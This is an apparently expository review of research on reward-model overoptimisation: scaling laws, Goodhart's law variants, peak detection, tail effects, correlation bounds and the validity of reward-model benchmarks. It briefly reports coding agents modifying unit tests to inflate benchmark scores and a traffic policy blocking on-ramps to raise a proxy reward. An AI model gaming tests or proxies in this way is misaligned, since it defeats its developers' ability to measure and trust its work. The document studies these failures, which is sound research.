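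In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three direct alignment methods and seven strengths of KL constraint. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For each method, the models' win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The smallest model got worse almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO, one of the three methods. With loose constraints, runs often did best after seeing only a quarter of the data, and further training made the summaries worse.

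Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the shape of their best-of-n curve, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning curve. The results therefore support a rise and fall, but not one particular formula for it.

A policy trained in this way still implies a reward for each answer, proportional to log(π(y)/π₀(y)). Rafailov and colleagues measured how often this implicit reward ranked pairs correctly and found that, within each model size, this accuracy had almost no relation to the win rate. One likely reason is that the training loss does not determine the probabilities of answers outside the dataset.

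### How much optimisation can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons help but did not find a formula for how much. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one in which the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the limit on the policy's KL divergence. K limits the average log ratio, while the limit used earlier applies to each answer's ratio.

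They derive this from a simple model in which the true rewards of a large pool of possible answers are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given request with probability p. The policy must pick a relevant answer, and the M comparisons are its only information about the rewards. Without them, its expected reward is μ.

The KL limit restricts the gain because a policy can only favour high-reward answers by departing from the base policy. With normally distributed rewards, a KL divergence of K allows a gain of at most σ√(2K). The data impose a separate limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given request, and they reveal nothing about any other answer. Even with exact knowledge of the compared answers' rewards, the policy could do no better than choose the best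 of them. The expected maximum of N normal draws exceeds their mean by at most σ√(2 log N). Together these limits give

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons comes close to this limit. They take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which gives their full ranking. A policy that selects from this ranking gets within a factor of about √2 of the limit when K and the dataset are large. The same rate of growth holds when the labels are noisy.

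Data have strongly diminishing returns under this formula. For example, if σ is 1, p is 1% and K does not set the limit, 100,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.90. Increasing the number of comparisons to a million raises that maximum by only 14%, to 4.45.

The practical advice is to raise K in step with log(pM). A smaller K leaves some of the data's value unused, while a larger one can't raise the limit and risks overoptimisation. Ten times as many comparisons would justify raising K by log 10, or about 2.3. In best-of-n, the KL formula is close to log n − 1 for large n, so n could grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. The advice gives only a rate of increase, because nobody knows p for a real dataset. A developer would first have to find a good K for one dataset by experiment, then raise it from there as the number of comparisons grows.

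The theory predicts that true reward levels off rather than falls as the proxy is optimised harder. The reward model in the proof scores each answer at its expected true reward given the comparisons, so optimising that score harder never lowers expected true reward. Real reward models don't have this property, so the theory can't be used to estimate how much true reward is lost when K is too large.

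Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 requests from a public collection of user conversations and compared 300 pairs of answers to each. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 by changing the number of requests. They then evaluated each proxy on 128 new requests with 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest gold reward it reached at any n.

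The formula a + b√(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks across the three proxy sizes. The fit was as good when a smoother way of favouring high-scoring answers replaced best-of-n. When noise made a third of the labels differ from the gold model's preference, the formula explained about 95% to 96%.

There is strong evidence that the gain grows slowly with M, but weaker evidence that it grows as √(log M). For the smallest proxy with exact labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. With noisy labels, log M did slightly better for that proxy. The two are hard to tell apart because √(log M) is almost a linear function of log M over the range tested. However, statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies with exact labels.

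The fits also concern the height of the peak, not the KL divergence where it occurs, so they test the advice on K only indirectly. Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies against their proxies, and they leave human preferences to future work.

### Curves measured against people and checkable answers

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, measured the early part of the curve using existing datasets in which several people had rated the same summaries, translations or stories. They multiplied each item's probability by e^(t × proxy score), rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1, and tracked the average human rating as t increased. This reweighting, known as exponential tilting, gives the highest average proxy score for any given KL divergence.

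They prove that the gain in human rating for small KL divergences is approximately

Ad + Bd²

with d again the square root of the KL divergence. This is the same shape as the best-of-n curve of Gao and colleagues, with A in place of α and B in place of −β, but here it comes from a proof. Let Z be the proxy score in standard deviations from its mean, and R̄ the true reward minus its mean. The coefficients are then

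A = √2 E[R̄Z]

B = E[R̄Z²] − ⅔ E[R̄Z] E[Z³]

A measures how closely the proxy and the true reward move together, and B is the first correction for curvature. Researchers can estimate both before any optimisation.

Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the curve for the rest. In most tests, one person's ratings served as the proxy for everyone else's. Optimising gently, to a KL divergence of 0.10, raised the average human rating by 0.215 on summaries and 0.852 on translations, with average prediction errors of 0.017 and 0.085. When GPT-4o's scores for summaries were the proxy, the average human rating rose by only 0.068, with an error of 0.012.

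But the tested range of KL divergence is very short. Even choosing the better of two answers usually gives 0.17 to 0.19, so nearly all best-of-n sampling falls outside that range. Choi and colleagues also trained a policy with DPO, using a second reward model instead of people as the target. The policy gained about half as much as tilting would have at the same KL divergence.

A forecast that is accurate at first can miss the downturn completely. In the three-answer example, A is 0.355 and B is 0.032, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.115 at a KL divergence of 0.10, close to the actual 0.112. But because both coefficients are positive, the formula also predicts that true reward will keep rising forever, although enough tilting leaves only padded answers. Choi and colleagues therefore make no forecast beyond the range they checked.

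Questions with known answers make it easier to track a policy throughout training. *Better Call Reward* describes training an 8-billion-parameter model on a proxy that counts citations, legal terms and words. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50% (chance level) to 7%. Almost all of this fall came from missing answers, as the share of responses that gave a yes or no dropped from 90% to 11%.

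The model had to put its answer last, and its responses grew until they filled the limit of 256 tokens (word pieces), which may have cut the answer off. This single run with a deliberately crude proxy is good evidence that optimisation can ruin usefulness while the proxy improves, but the size of the fall doesn't carry over to learned reward models.

An automatic checker is also a proxy, and selecting the answers it accepts can favour its mistakes. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. About 1% of the accepted answers are wrong if a model solves a problem half the time, but about half are wrong if it solves the problem only 1% of the time. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves a related result for mathematical problems on which only one of N attempts passes the checker: the expected share of false passes rises with N. Harder selection therefore needs a stricter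 checker or people to recheck a sample of accepted answers.

### Detecting the peak

During a training run, a developer needs to know whether true reward has already peaked. *Better Call Reward* uses the correlation between proxy and true reward over recent answers as one of its running diagnostics. Under exponential tilting, true reward changes with t at a rate exactly equal to the covariance of true and proxy reward under the current policy. True reward therefore rises while the correlation is positive and stops rising when it reaches zero.

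This is only approximate for best-of-n, but it works well in the three-answer example. The correlation is 0.89 at n = 1 and 0.61 at n = 4. It drops below zero at n = 8, just before true reward peaks at n = 9, and is close to −1 by n = 30. The developer has to recalculate the correlation on the current policy's answers, which requires new measurements of true reward throughout the run.

In the legal experiment, the correlation stayed near zero throughout training and ended at −0.02. The model started at chance, so there was no healthy early period for comparison. The other diagnostic, the proxy's rise minus the scaled rise in true reward, ended at about 1.1.

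True reward hid much of the damage because it scored a correct answer as 1, a wrong answer as −1 and a missing answer as 0. The model's average true reward on the test questions fell only from 0.10 to about 0.04, even though its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points. A third diagnostic, which scored how lawyerly a response looked using the same features as the proxy, rose close to its maximum and then barely differed between right and wrong answers.

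Developers who use best-of-n can instead choose n in advance. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, collect true and proxy rewards for a sample of the base policy's answers. They convert each proxy reward into its percentile u, between 0 and 1, and solve

∫ r(u)(1 + n log u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

where r(u) is the true reward at that percentile and the integral runs from 0 to 1. The solution is the n at which true reward stops rising. In the three-answer example it is 8.6, which rounds to the correct value of 9. The method also found the peak in their tests, which used a gold reward model as the target.

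The true-reward curve can have more than one turning point, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it has at most one for any bounded true reward. Suppose we add a fourth kind of answer that has a true reward of 1 and the highest proxy reward, and replaces one plain answer in every 10,000 answers. True reward still peaks at 0.892 at n = 9, but it falls to about 0.05 at n = 450 and then climbs to 0.99 at n = 50,000. The claim holds if true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, as it does in the original example. Otherwise the equation can have several solutions, some of which may be low points.

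Both approaches need measurements of the target. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) proposes a stopping rule that uses only the proxy's scores. It models best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct and wrong answers. When scores are normally distributed, wrong answers can win at large n if their scores are much more spread out than those of correct answers. The rule estimates this risk from the shape of the score distribution, so it depends on correct and wrong answers forming separate groups. It may not work if wrong answers score higher on average, which is when a developer most needs a warning. *Whether or Where?* (2026) also examines the highest scores for signs of reward hacking, but presents its method as a pre-deployment audit that requires independently verified answers.

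## Why does optimisation widen the gap, and what limits the loss?

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a proxy can break its link with the target: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They often occur together but need different remedies. A purely regressional effect doesn't make harder optimisation harmful.

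Measuring the average true reward of answers with the same proxy score helps to distinguish the causes of a widening gap. Best-of-n and exponential tilting select answers by proxy score alone, so they make high scores more common but leave the average true reward at each score unchanged. Harder selection therefore keeps increasing true reward if this average keeps rising with the score, but eventually reduces it if the average falls at the highest scores. If the average at a given score differs between the base policy and the optimised policy, optimisation has done something other than select by proxy score.

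### Regressional: selecting for the error

A noisy proxy is enough to cause the regressional effect. If the proxy is R̂ = R + ξ, where the error ξ is independent of the true reward R, an answer with a very high proxy score probably has both a high true reward and a large positive error, because both raise the score.

Suppose R and ξ are both normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and an answer has a proxy score of 4. Its error must be 4 − R, so the probability of each possible R is proportional to

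e^(−R²/2) × e^(−(4 − R)²/2) = e^(−4) × e^(−(R − 2)²)

Given a proxy score of 4, the true reward follows a normal curve centred on 2, so the expected true reward is half the proxy score. In general, it is the proxy score times Var(R) / (Var(R) + Var(ξ)). A score of 8 implies an expected true reward of 4, so the gap doubles from 2 to 4 even though the answer is better.

Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact proxy can avoid this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls it the easiest of the four to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. Both claims are right, because the calculation above corrects the estimate of the true reward but doesn't recover the reward lost to noise. It improves the choice of answer only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, a score of 3 with an error variance of 0.2 implies an expected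 true reward of 2.5, while a score of 4 with an error variance of 1 implies only 2.

A second measurement with independent errors would reveal the effect. Answers that scored 4 on the first proxy would average about 2 on the second, and those that scored 8 would average about 4.

### Extremal: leaving the familiar range

The extremal effect occurs when optimisation reaches scores at which the usual relationship between proxy and target no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two versions. In one, the proxy is a simplification that works only in the range of the data used to fit it. Suppose the true value of an answer L hundred words long is L − 0.1L². This is close to a straight line up to 200 words, so a reward model trained on short answers might learn that longer is better. It would keep giving higher scores to longer answers beyond 500 words, where the true value peaks, and would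 give a high score at 1,000 words, where the true value is zero.

In the other version, a different process takes over at extreme values. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for, which changes the link between measured wind speed and damage. Padded answers are another such case. In the three-answer example, the average true reward rises from 0.4 at a proxy score of 0.4 to 1.0 at a score of 0.8, then falls to 0 at a score of 1.0.

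*Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers extremal effects harder to anticipate. A developer could not learn about padded answers by studying good and plain ones. To find out about them, the developer needs to draw many answers and have people rate the few with the highest proxy scores.

### Causal: changing the score without changing the target

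When two things are correlated but neither causes the other, changing one may leave the other unchanged. In Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, a teacher who coaches general test-taking skill weakens the correlation between two tests, because that skill was part of why they were correlated, while a teacher who alters the marks changes only the measure.

Gao and colleagues apply this to reward models that use length as a stand-in for quality. If longer answers are better only because they tend to be more informative, optimisation can lengthen answers without improving them. They expected this effect to look much like the regressional effect in their experiments.

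The harm depends, though, on how the longer answers are produced. If best-of-n picks long answers from the base policy, they are still more informative on average, because the base policy's correlation holds among them. But training can teach a model to lengthen its answers without adding information. To check for this causal effect, a developer can compare selected and trained answers that have the same proxy score. If the trained ones have a lower true reward, training has changed the relationship between proxy and true reward. Gao and colleagues' curves of gold reward against proxy reward were similar for best-of-n and reinforcement learning, so there is little sign of this effect in their experiment.

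### Adversarial: someone else is optimising too

Adversarial effects require another agent with its own goals. Sometimes this agent acts before the selection. Suppose a regulator scores options by the regulator's goal plus an irrelevant feature X, which averages zero. An agent that knows this promotes options for which the agent's goal multiplied by X is high. Over all the options, this product is uncorrelated with the agent's goal, because X is negative as often as positive. But the regulator's selection favours options with a positive X, and among those the agent has promoted the ones that suit its own goal.

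In other cases, the regulator's incentive gives the agent a reason to game the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) cites reports that coding agents modified unit tests to improve their benchmark performance, which fits the same pattern.

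This category describes who causes the failure rather than its statistical form, since an agent can exploit any of the other three mechanisms. The sign of it is that the agent's behaviour depends on what it knows about the scoring. A developer could test for this by comparing an agent that knows the measure with one scored by an undisclosed measure of the same target. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to use adversarial strategies, and warned that their scaling laws might not hold for models that could.

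### The covariance identity

The correlation between proxy and true reward can warn of a peak because, under exponential tilting, true reward rises exactly while the two covary positively under the current policy. To derive this, let λ measure how hard we optimise and write the tilted version of the base policy π₀ as

π_λ(y) = π₀(y) e^(λR̂(y)) / Z(λ)

Here Z(λ) is the sum of π₀(y) e^(λR̂(y)) over all answers. The derivative of log Z(λ) is the average proxy reward under the current policy, J-hat(λ). The log probability of an answer therefore changes at the rate R̂(y) − J-hat(λ), which means that answers scoring above the current average become more likely and the rest become less likely. Multiplying this rate by π_λ(y) R(y) and adding up over all answers gives

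dJ/dλ = E[R (R̂ − J-hat)] = Cov(R, R̂)

with both the average and the covariance taken under π_λ. Putting R̂ in place of R shows that proxy reward rises at a rate equal to its own variance, so it never falls.

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, uses the same calculation for a policy whose mix of requests is tilted, and adds a condition for the gap. Subtracting one rate from the other shows that J-hat − J grows while the error R̂ − R covaries positively with the proxy. In the three-answer example:

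| λ | True reward J | Proxy reward J-hat | Covariance of R and R̂ | Gap J-hat − J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.576 | 0.526 | 0.047 | −0.050 |
| 4 | 0.771 | 0.689 | 0.037 | −0.082 |
| 7 | 0.828 | 0.777 | 0.001 | −0.051 |
| 15 | 0.598 | 0.879 | −0.048 | 0.280 |

The signed gap starts to rise just below λ = 4, but true reward keeps improving until λ = 7.1, so, as under best-of-n, the signed gap doesn't show where true reward peaks.

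*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the total gain in true reward instead of its rate. The gain equals the covariance, under the base policy, between true reward and the weight e^(λR̂)/Z(λ). A developer who has the true and proxy rewards for a sample of the base policy's answers can therefore estimate the result of tilting before training. The estimates usually stabilised with fewer than 1,000 answers per request, but they needed more when λ was large, because a few high-scoring answers then carry most of the weight.

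Tilting achieves the highest possible value of the reward being optimised at a given KL divergence, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared standard methods with it on summarisation and safety tasks. Best-of-n came close to this limit, while the training methods PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short. The researchers did not test for reward hacking, and being close to the limit is no advantage if the reward is a flawed proxy. In the three-answer example, best-of-9 has a KL divergence of 1.02, a proxy reward of 0.803 and a true reward of 0.892. Tilting to the same KL divergence raises proxy reward slightly, to 0.806, but lowers true reward to about 0.82, because more of the answers are padded.

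In their analysis, the loss from using a proxy R̂ in place of the true reward R depends on e^(λ(R̂ − R)), so a large error on a few answers matters far more than a small error on many. If the errors of k reward models are independent and average to zero, optimising the average of the models approaches the result of optimising the true reward, with a shortfall that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Averaging does not remove errors that the models share, such as all of them giving padded answers the top score.

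### Why the tail of the error matters

In the normal example, the target rose by half as much as the proxy, however extreme the score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that this result depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. They keep only the answers whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, and track the target as they raise the threshold.

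Comparing two answers shows why the tail matters. One has a true reward of 1 and the other 0, so the worse answer needs an error larger by 1 to pass the threshold. The table gives the ratio of the better answer's chance of passing to the worse one's.

| Distribution of the error | Threshold 2 | Threshold 5 | Threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 7.0 | 110 | 15,000 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
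| Power law, P(ξ > x) = x^(−2.5) for x ≥ 1 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

With normal errors, raising the selection threshold favours better answers more and more strongly. With exponential errors, their advantage stays the same, so the average true reward of the selected answers levels off. For example, it levels off at about 0.90 if true reward is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the average error is 0.1. With power-law errors, the advantage disappears as the threshold rises, because a worse answer needs only a slightly larger error to pass, and at a high threshold that error is almost as likely. The average true reward first rises, then falls back to its level without selection.

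El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule that, for power-law errors, the selected share should be at least √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and target before selection. A correlation of 0.99 would justify keeping the top 14%, but keeping only the top 1% would require 0.99995. Best-of-100 is about as selective as keeping the top 1%, and few reward models reach that correlation.

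All of this assumes that the error is independent of the target. Under that assumption, a higher true reward can only help an answer to pass the threshold, so the selected answers are never worse on average than unselected ones, though they may be no better. The three-answer example behaves differently because its errors depend on the target, with the large positive error belonging to the worst answer. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that such dependence can make the expected target fall without limit as the threshold rises, even if the error has the same mean and variance at every level of the target. In their construction, worse outcomes have heavier-tailed errors.

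Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sort the outcomes by what happens to the target. In the benign case, the correlation between proxy and target among the selected answers goes to zero, but the target still goes to its maximum. In the weak case, the target stays below some limit short of its maximum, and in the strong case it goes to its minimum. (El-Mhamdi and Hoang used "strong" for a negative correlation among the selected answers, so their power-law example is strong by the 2024 definition and weak by the 2025 one.)

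They find that normally distributed targets and errors are benign even when correlated with each other, as long as the target varies more than the error. They also construct a strong case, in which large errors occur with low targets. The target then falls roughly as (η/m)^(b−1), where m is the threshold, η is the smallest possible error and b is larger for lighter tails. A lighter tail makes the target fall faster, because in this construction a very large error requires an even lower target. The independent case would suggest the reverse. Predicting the effect on the target therefore requires knowing which answers have large errors, as well as the tail of the error.

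In the benign example with normal distributions and equal variances, the correlation between proxy and target falls towards zero among answers above a rising threshold. Under exponential tilting it stays at 0.71, because tilting shifts a normal distribution without narrowing it. A developer who watches the correlation for signs of a peak should therefore measure it on all of the current policy's answers, not only the highest-scoring ones.

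Heavy tails can also make a KL penalty ineffective. According to Majka and El-Mhamdi, Kwa and colleagues proved in 2024 that when rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy always has an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a small KL penalty and a low true reward. Under the power law in the table, for example, errors above a million have a probability of 10^(−15). A policy that gives answers with such errors one time in a thousand and otherwise follows the base policy has a KL divergence of at most 0.035, yet its average proxy reward is more than 1,000 higher. If the error is independent of the target, true reward doesn't change. With normal errors of variance 1, the same KL divergence would allow the average error to rise by at most 0.26.

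A reward model with a limited range of scores can't have an infinite tail, so these limiting results don't apply to it literally. It's also unclear how common heavy tails are in practice, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical studies. But a limited range doesn't make a proxy safe. In the three-answer example, full optimisation loses everything even though no score exceeds 1.

### A geometric account

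Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain the rise and fall in true reward without relying on noise or tails in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They represent a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and any average reward is a linear function on it. Optimising the proxy means moving through the solid in the direction in which the proxy rises fastest. If that direction is less than 90° from the one in which the true reward rises fastest, both rise at first. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and the true reward may fall along the new direction.

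For a single request with three kinds of answer, the solid is a triangle, and each side is the set of points where one kind has zero probability. Suppose a different reward model scores good, plain and padded answers at 0.9, 0 and 1. Its direction is 88.6° from the true reward's. Starting from the base policy, steepest ascent on the proxy replaces plain answers with a mixture of good and padded ones, and true reward rises from 0.576 to 0.591. Once the plain answers are gone, the proxy can rise further only by replacing good answers with padded ones, and true reward falls to 0.

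The original reward model, with scores of 0.8, 0.4 and 1, is at 102.5° to the true reward, so steepest ascent would lower true reward from the first step. Tilting and best-of-n raise it for quite a while, because tilting changes each answer's probability in proportion to its current value, and rare padded answers therefore gain probability slowly at first. The early improvement depends as much on the base policy as on the reward model.

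Karwowski and colleagues tested proxies in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and random ones. The proxies mixed the true reward with a second random reward in varying proportions. True reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases. This figure depends on how they generated the proxies, so it isn't an estimate of how often real reward models fail.

They also prove that, if the angle is at most θ, training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance moved falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector, after removing the part that can't affect the ranking of policies. In the triangle, this rule stops training exactly where the plain answers run out. It prevented every decline in their experiments, but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it stops before any true reward within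 the angle θ could fall, although most of them would have kept rising. The rule gives no protection if the real angle is larger than θ.

### A lower bound from correlation

A developer is more likely to know how well the proxy correlates with true reward on the base policy's answers. *Correlated Proxies* requires only that this correlation, r, is positive. It calls a proxy hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed correlates with short journeys under ordinary driving. A policy that optimised average speed had automated cars block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved freely while everyone behind the automated cars waited.

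The paper's main theorem limits the damage. Let ΔJ and ΔJ-hat be the changes in true and proxy reward from the base policy, each divided by its standard deviation under the base policy. Then

ΔJ ≥ (1/r) × (ΔJ-hat − √((1 − r²) χ²))

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the sum of π(y)²/π₀(y) over all answers, minus 1. The theorem requires that the new policy never does anything that has zero probability under the base policy. In the three-answer example r is 0.895, and best-of-n gives the following values:

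| n | χ² divergence | Lower bound on ΔJ | Actual ΔJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| 9 | 2.3 | 0.88 | 1.13 |
| 30 | 7.6 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 39.6 | −0.77 | −0.75 |

The bound is very close here, but using it requires a good estimate of r. A sample of 100 answers from the base policy has a 37% chance of including no padded ones. In that case, the estimated correlation would be 1, and the formula would give a gain of more than 2 standard deviations at n = 100 instead of a loss of 0.75.

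The theorem suggests penalising the chi-squared divergence instead of the KL divergence, since it grows much faster when a policy favours answers the base policy rarely gave. For tasks with several steps, it also suggests comparing how often the two policies reach each state, not just which actions they choose, because small changes in action can add up to a very different state. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the base policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands), and optimising the proxy without a penalty gave −599. A KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, slightly worse than not optimising. Penalising differences in visited states and actions gave −48.9 with KL and −47.6 with chi-squared, so nearly all of the benefit came from including visited states in the comparison rather than from the choice of divergence.

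In a language model test with a larger reward model as the target, training with the chi-squared penalty raised the true reward from 16.37 to 16.94, and training with the KL penalty raised it to 16.81. The difference between the two results is smaller than the variation between training runs with the KL penalty. The reported results also use the best penalty strength for each method, which a developer could find only by measuring true reward.

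Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy against the worst true reward that is consistent with r. They assume that r is known and place no other restriction on the true reward apart from fixing its mean and variance under the base policy. Solving for this worst case gives a tighter bound:

ΔJ ≥ r ΔJ-hat − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − ΔJ-hat²)

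At n = 100 the bound is −0.75, the same as the actual change. They match exactly because the example has only three kinds of answer. The mean, variance and correlation then leave only two possible true rewards, and the example uses the one that is worse for this policy. With more kinds of answer, the actual result could be far better than the bound.

Both bounds are positive under the same condition, that ΔJ-hat exceeds √((1 − r²) χ²), so the tighter bound doesn't certify any additional policies as improvements. In the example, this condition holds up to n = 54. The tighter bound does give a better estimate of how much a policy could lose or is sure to gain. In five simulated environments, Liu and colleagues trained policies that had better worst-case rewards than those trained with the earlier penalty.

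### How much information would a safe proxy need?

Limits on the policy would be unnecessary if people could specify a proxy that is safe to optimise fully. Marklund and colleagues argue that in complex environments this takes an impractical amount of information. They consider a highly capable agent that knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward, where the reward depends only on the outcome. For the agent's expected true reward to reach a safety threshold V, the proxy must contain at least

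(1/p) × D(V ‖ v)

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one specified outcome. The number v is roughly the true reward from optimising an arbitrary objective, plus half its standard deviation. D(V ‖ v) is the KL divergence between two coin flips with success probabilities V and v. The factor 1/p appears because naming one safe outcome isn't enough. That outcome may be unattainable, so the proxy also has to identify alternatives.

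With invented values of V = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p = one in a million, D is 2.3 bits and the bound is 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes. That is much less than an ordinary set of human comparisons. Marklund and colleagues, however, suggest that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent could take terabytes, and that millions or billions of outcomes might be needed. But D grows only with the logarithm of 1/v, so for D to reach one terabyte at V = 0.5, v would have to be about 2^(−16 trillion). The argument therefore depends on acceptable outcomes being extremely rare among all possible ones.

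It also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one gives no information about the others. Human preferences are not independent in this way, and reward models are useful only because they generalise. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that 1/p could remain large even then, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances. It is still unknown how much information a proxy needs when preferences also follow patterns across groups.

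Their last theorem concerns gentle optimisation. If some policies chosen without any information are better than others, then for any information budget, however small, there is a proxy within the budget and a λ above zero for which the tilted policy beats the best uninformed policy. This is because, by the covariance identity, true reward initially rises as λ increases from zero whenever the proxy has positive covariance with it under the starting policy. The theorem doesn't give a safe upper limit for λ.

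## Do test scores for reward models predict the results of training on them?

Developers want to choose the reward model that will produce the best policy. Training a policy on each candidate is expensive, so they usually compare scores on a reward-model benchmark instead. The benchmark score is itself a proxy for how useful the reward model is for training a policy or selecting answers. Psychologists call a test score's agreement with such an outside result criterion validity. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists correlation with the trained policy's performance among the requirements for a good reward-model benchmark. Several groups have measured that correlation, and their results range from below zero to nearly 1.

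### What the benchmarks contain

RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, is the best-known benchmark of this kind. Each item has a request, a better answer and a worse one, and a reward model gets the item right if it scores the better answer higher. The result is a ranking accuracy, and guessing would score 50%. By the counts in *Reason Only When Needed* (2026), the benchmark has 2,985 items covering ordinary chat, harder chat, reasoning and safety.

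*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, has 1,865 requests. Most come with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. One request asks for the root meaning of "politics" with an emoji at the end of every sentence, and only one of the four answers follows that instruction. A separate set of requests has many right answers. If the request is to name a colour of the rainbow, a reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, without scoring red much higher than green.

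About 70% of the requests come from unpublished conversations with real users, so models are less likely to have already trained on them. Reward models score about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench. Scores on the two benchmarks also agree less closely for publicly released reward models than for those Malik and colleagues trained. They see this as a possible sign that developers had tuned the released models to the older benchmark.

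### Selecting answers and training on them

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* describes an experiment with ten reward models that differed in how many of their training labels the researchers had flipped at random. Each model in turn served as the true reward, with the other nine as proxies. For each of the 90 pairings, the researchers divided the true reward gained by optimising the proxy by the true reward gained by optimising the true reward directly. The proxy's accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation with this ratio of 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the pairings fell in the same order on both measures.

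This is a fairly easy test for a benchmark. The 90 pairings reuse the same ten models, and random label errors don't resemble the errors that real reward models share, such as overrating long responses. Even so, training on reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced policies of quite different quality.

The most predictive test items also differed by method. For best-of-n, they compared a middling answer with a poor one. For PPO, they compared a very good answer with a middling one, probably because PPO moves the policy further towards high-scoring answers. Taking the test answers from the policy to be optimised didn't consistently improve the predictions. Accuracy on maths requests had a correlation with maths results of 0.61 for best-of-n, but only 0.15 for PPO. The researchers suggest that different kinds of request affect one another during training.

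Malik and colleagues found a much larger difference between selection and training. To test selection, they had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, write 16 answers to each request from seven ability benchmarks. Each of 113 reward models then picked the answers it scored highest. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of their picks.

For training, they used 17 reward models and PPO, with the same language model as the starting policy. Its average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before training. (The last two columns use different sets of tasks, so their levels aren't comparable.)

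| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, with matching training requests | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, deliberately weak | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, with different training requests | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

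In the individual results for all 17 reward models, the correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the result after PPO is 0.72. Without the three deliberately weak models, it is −0.72. For the same 14 models, the correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and best-of-16 results is 0.66. The benchmark therefore identifies broken reward models, but a developer who chose the top scorer for PPO would have got the worst policy of the 14.

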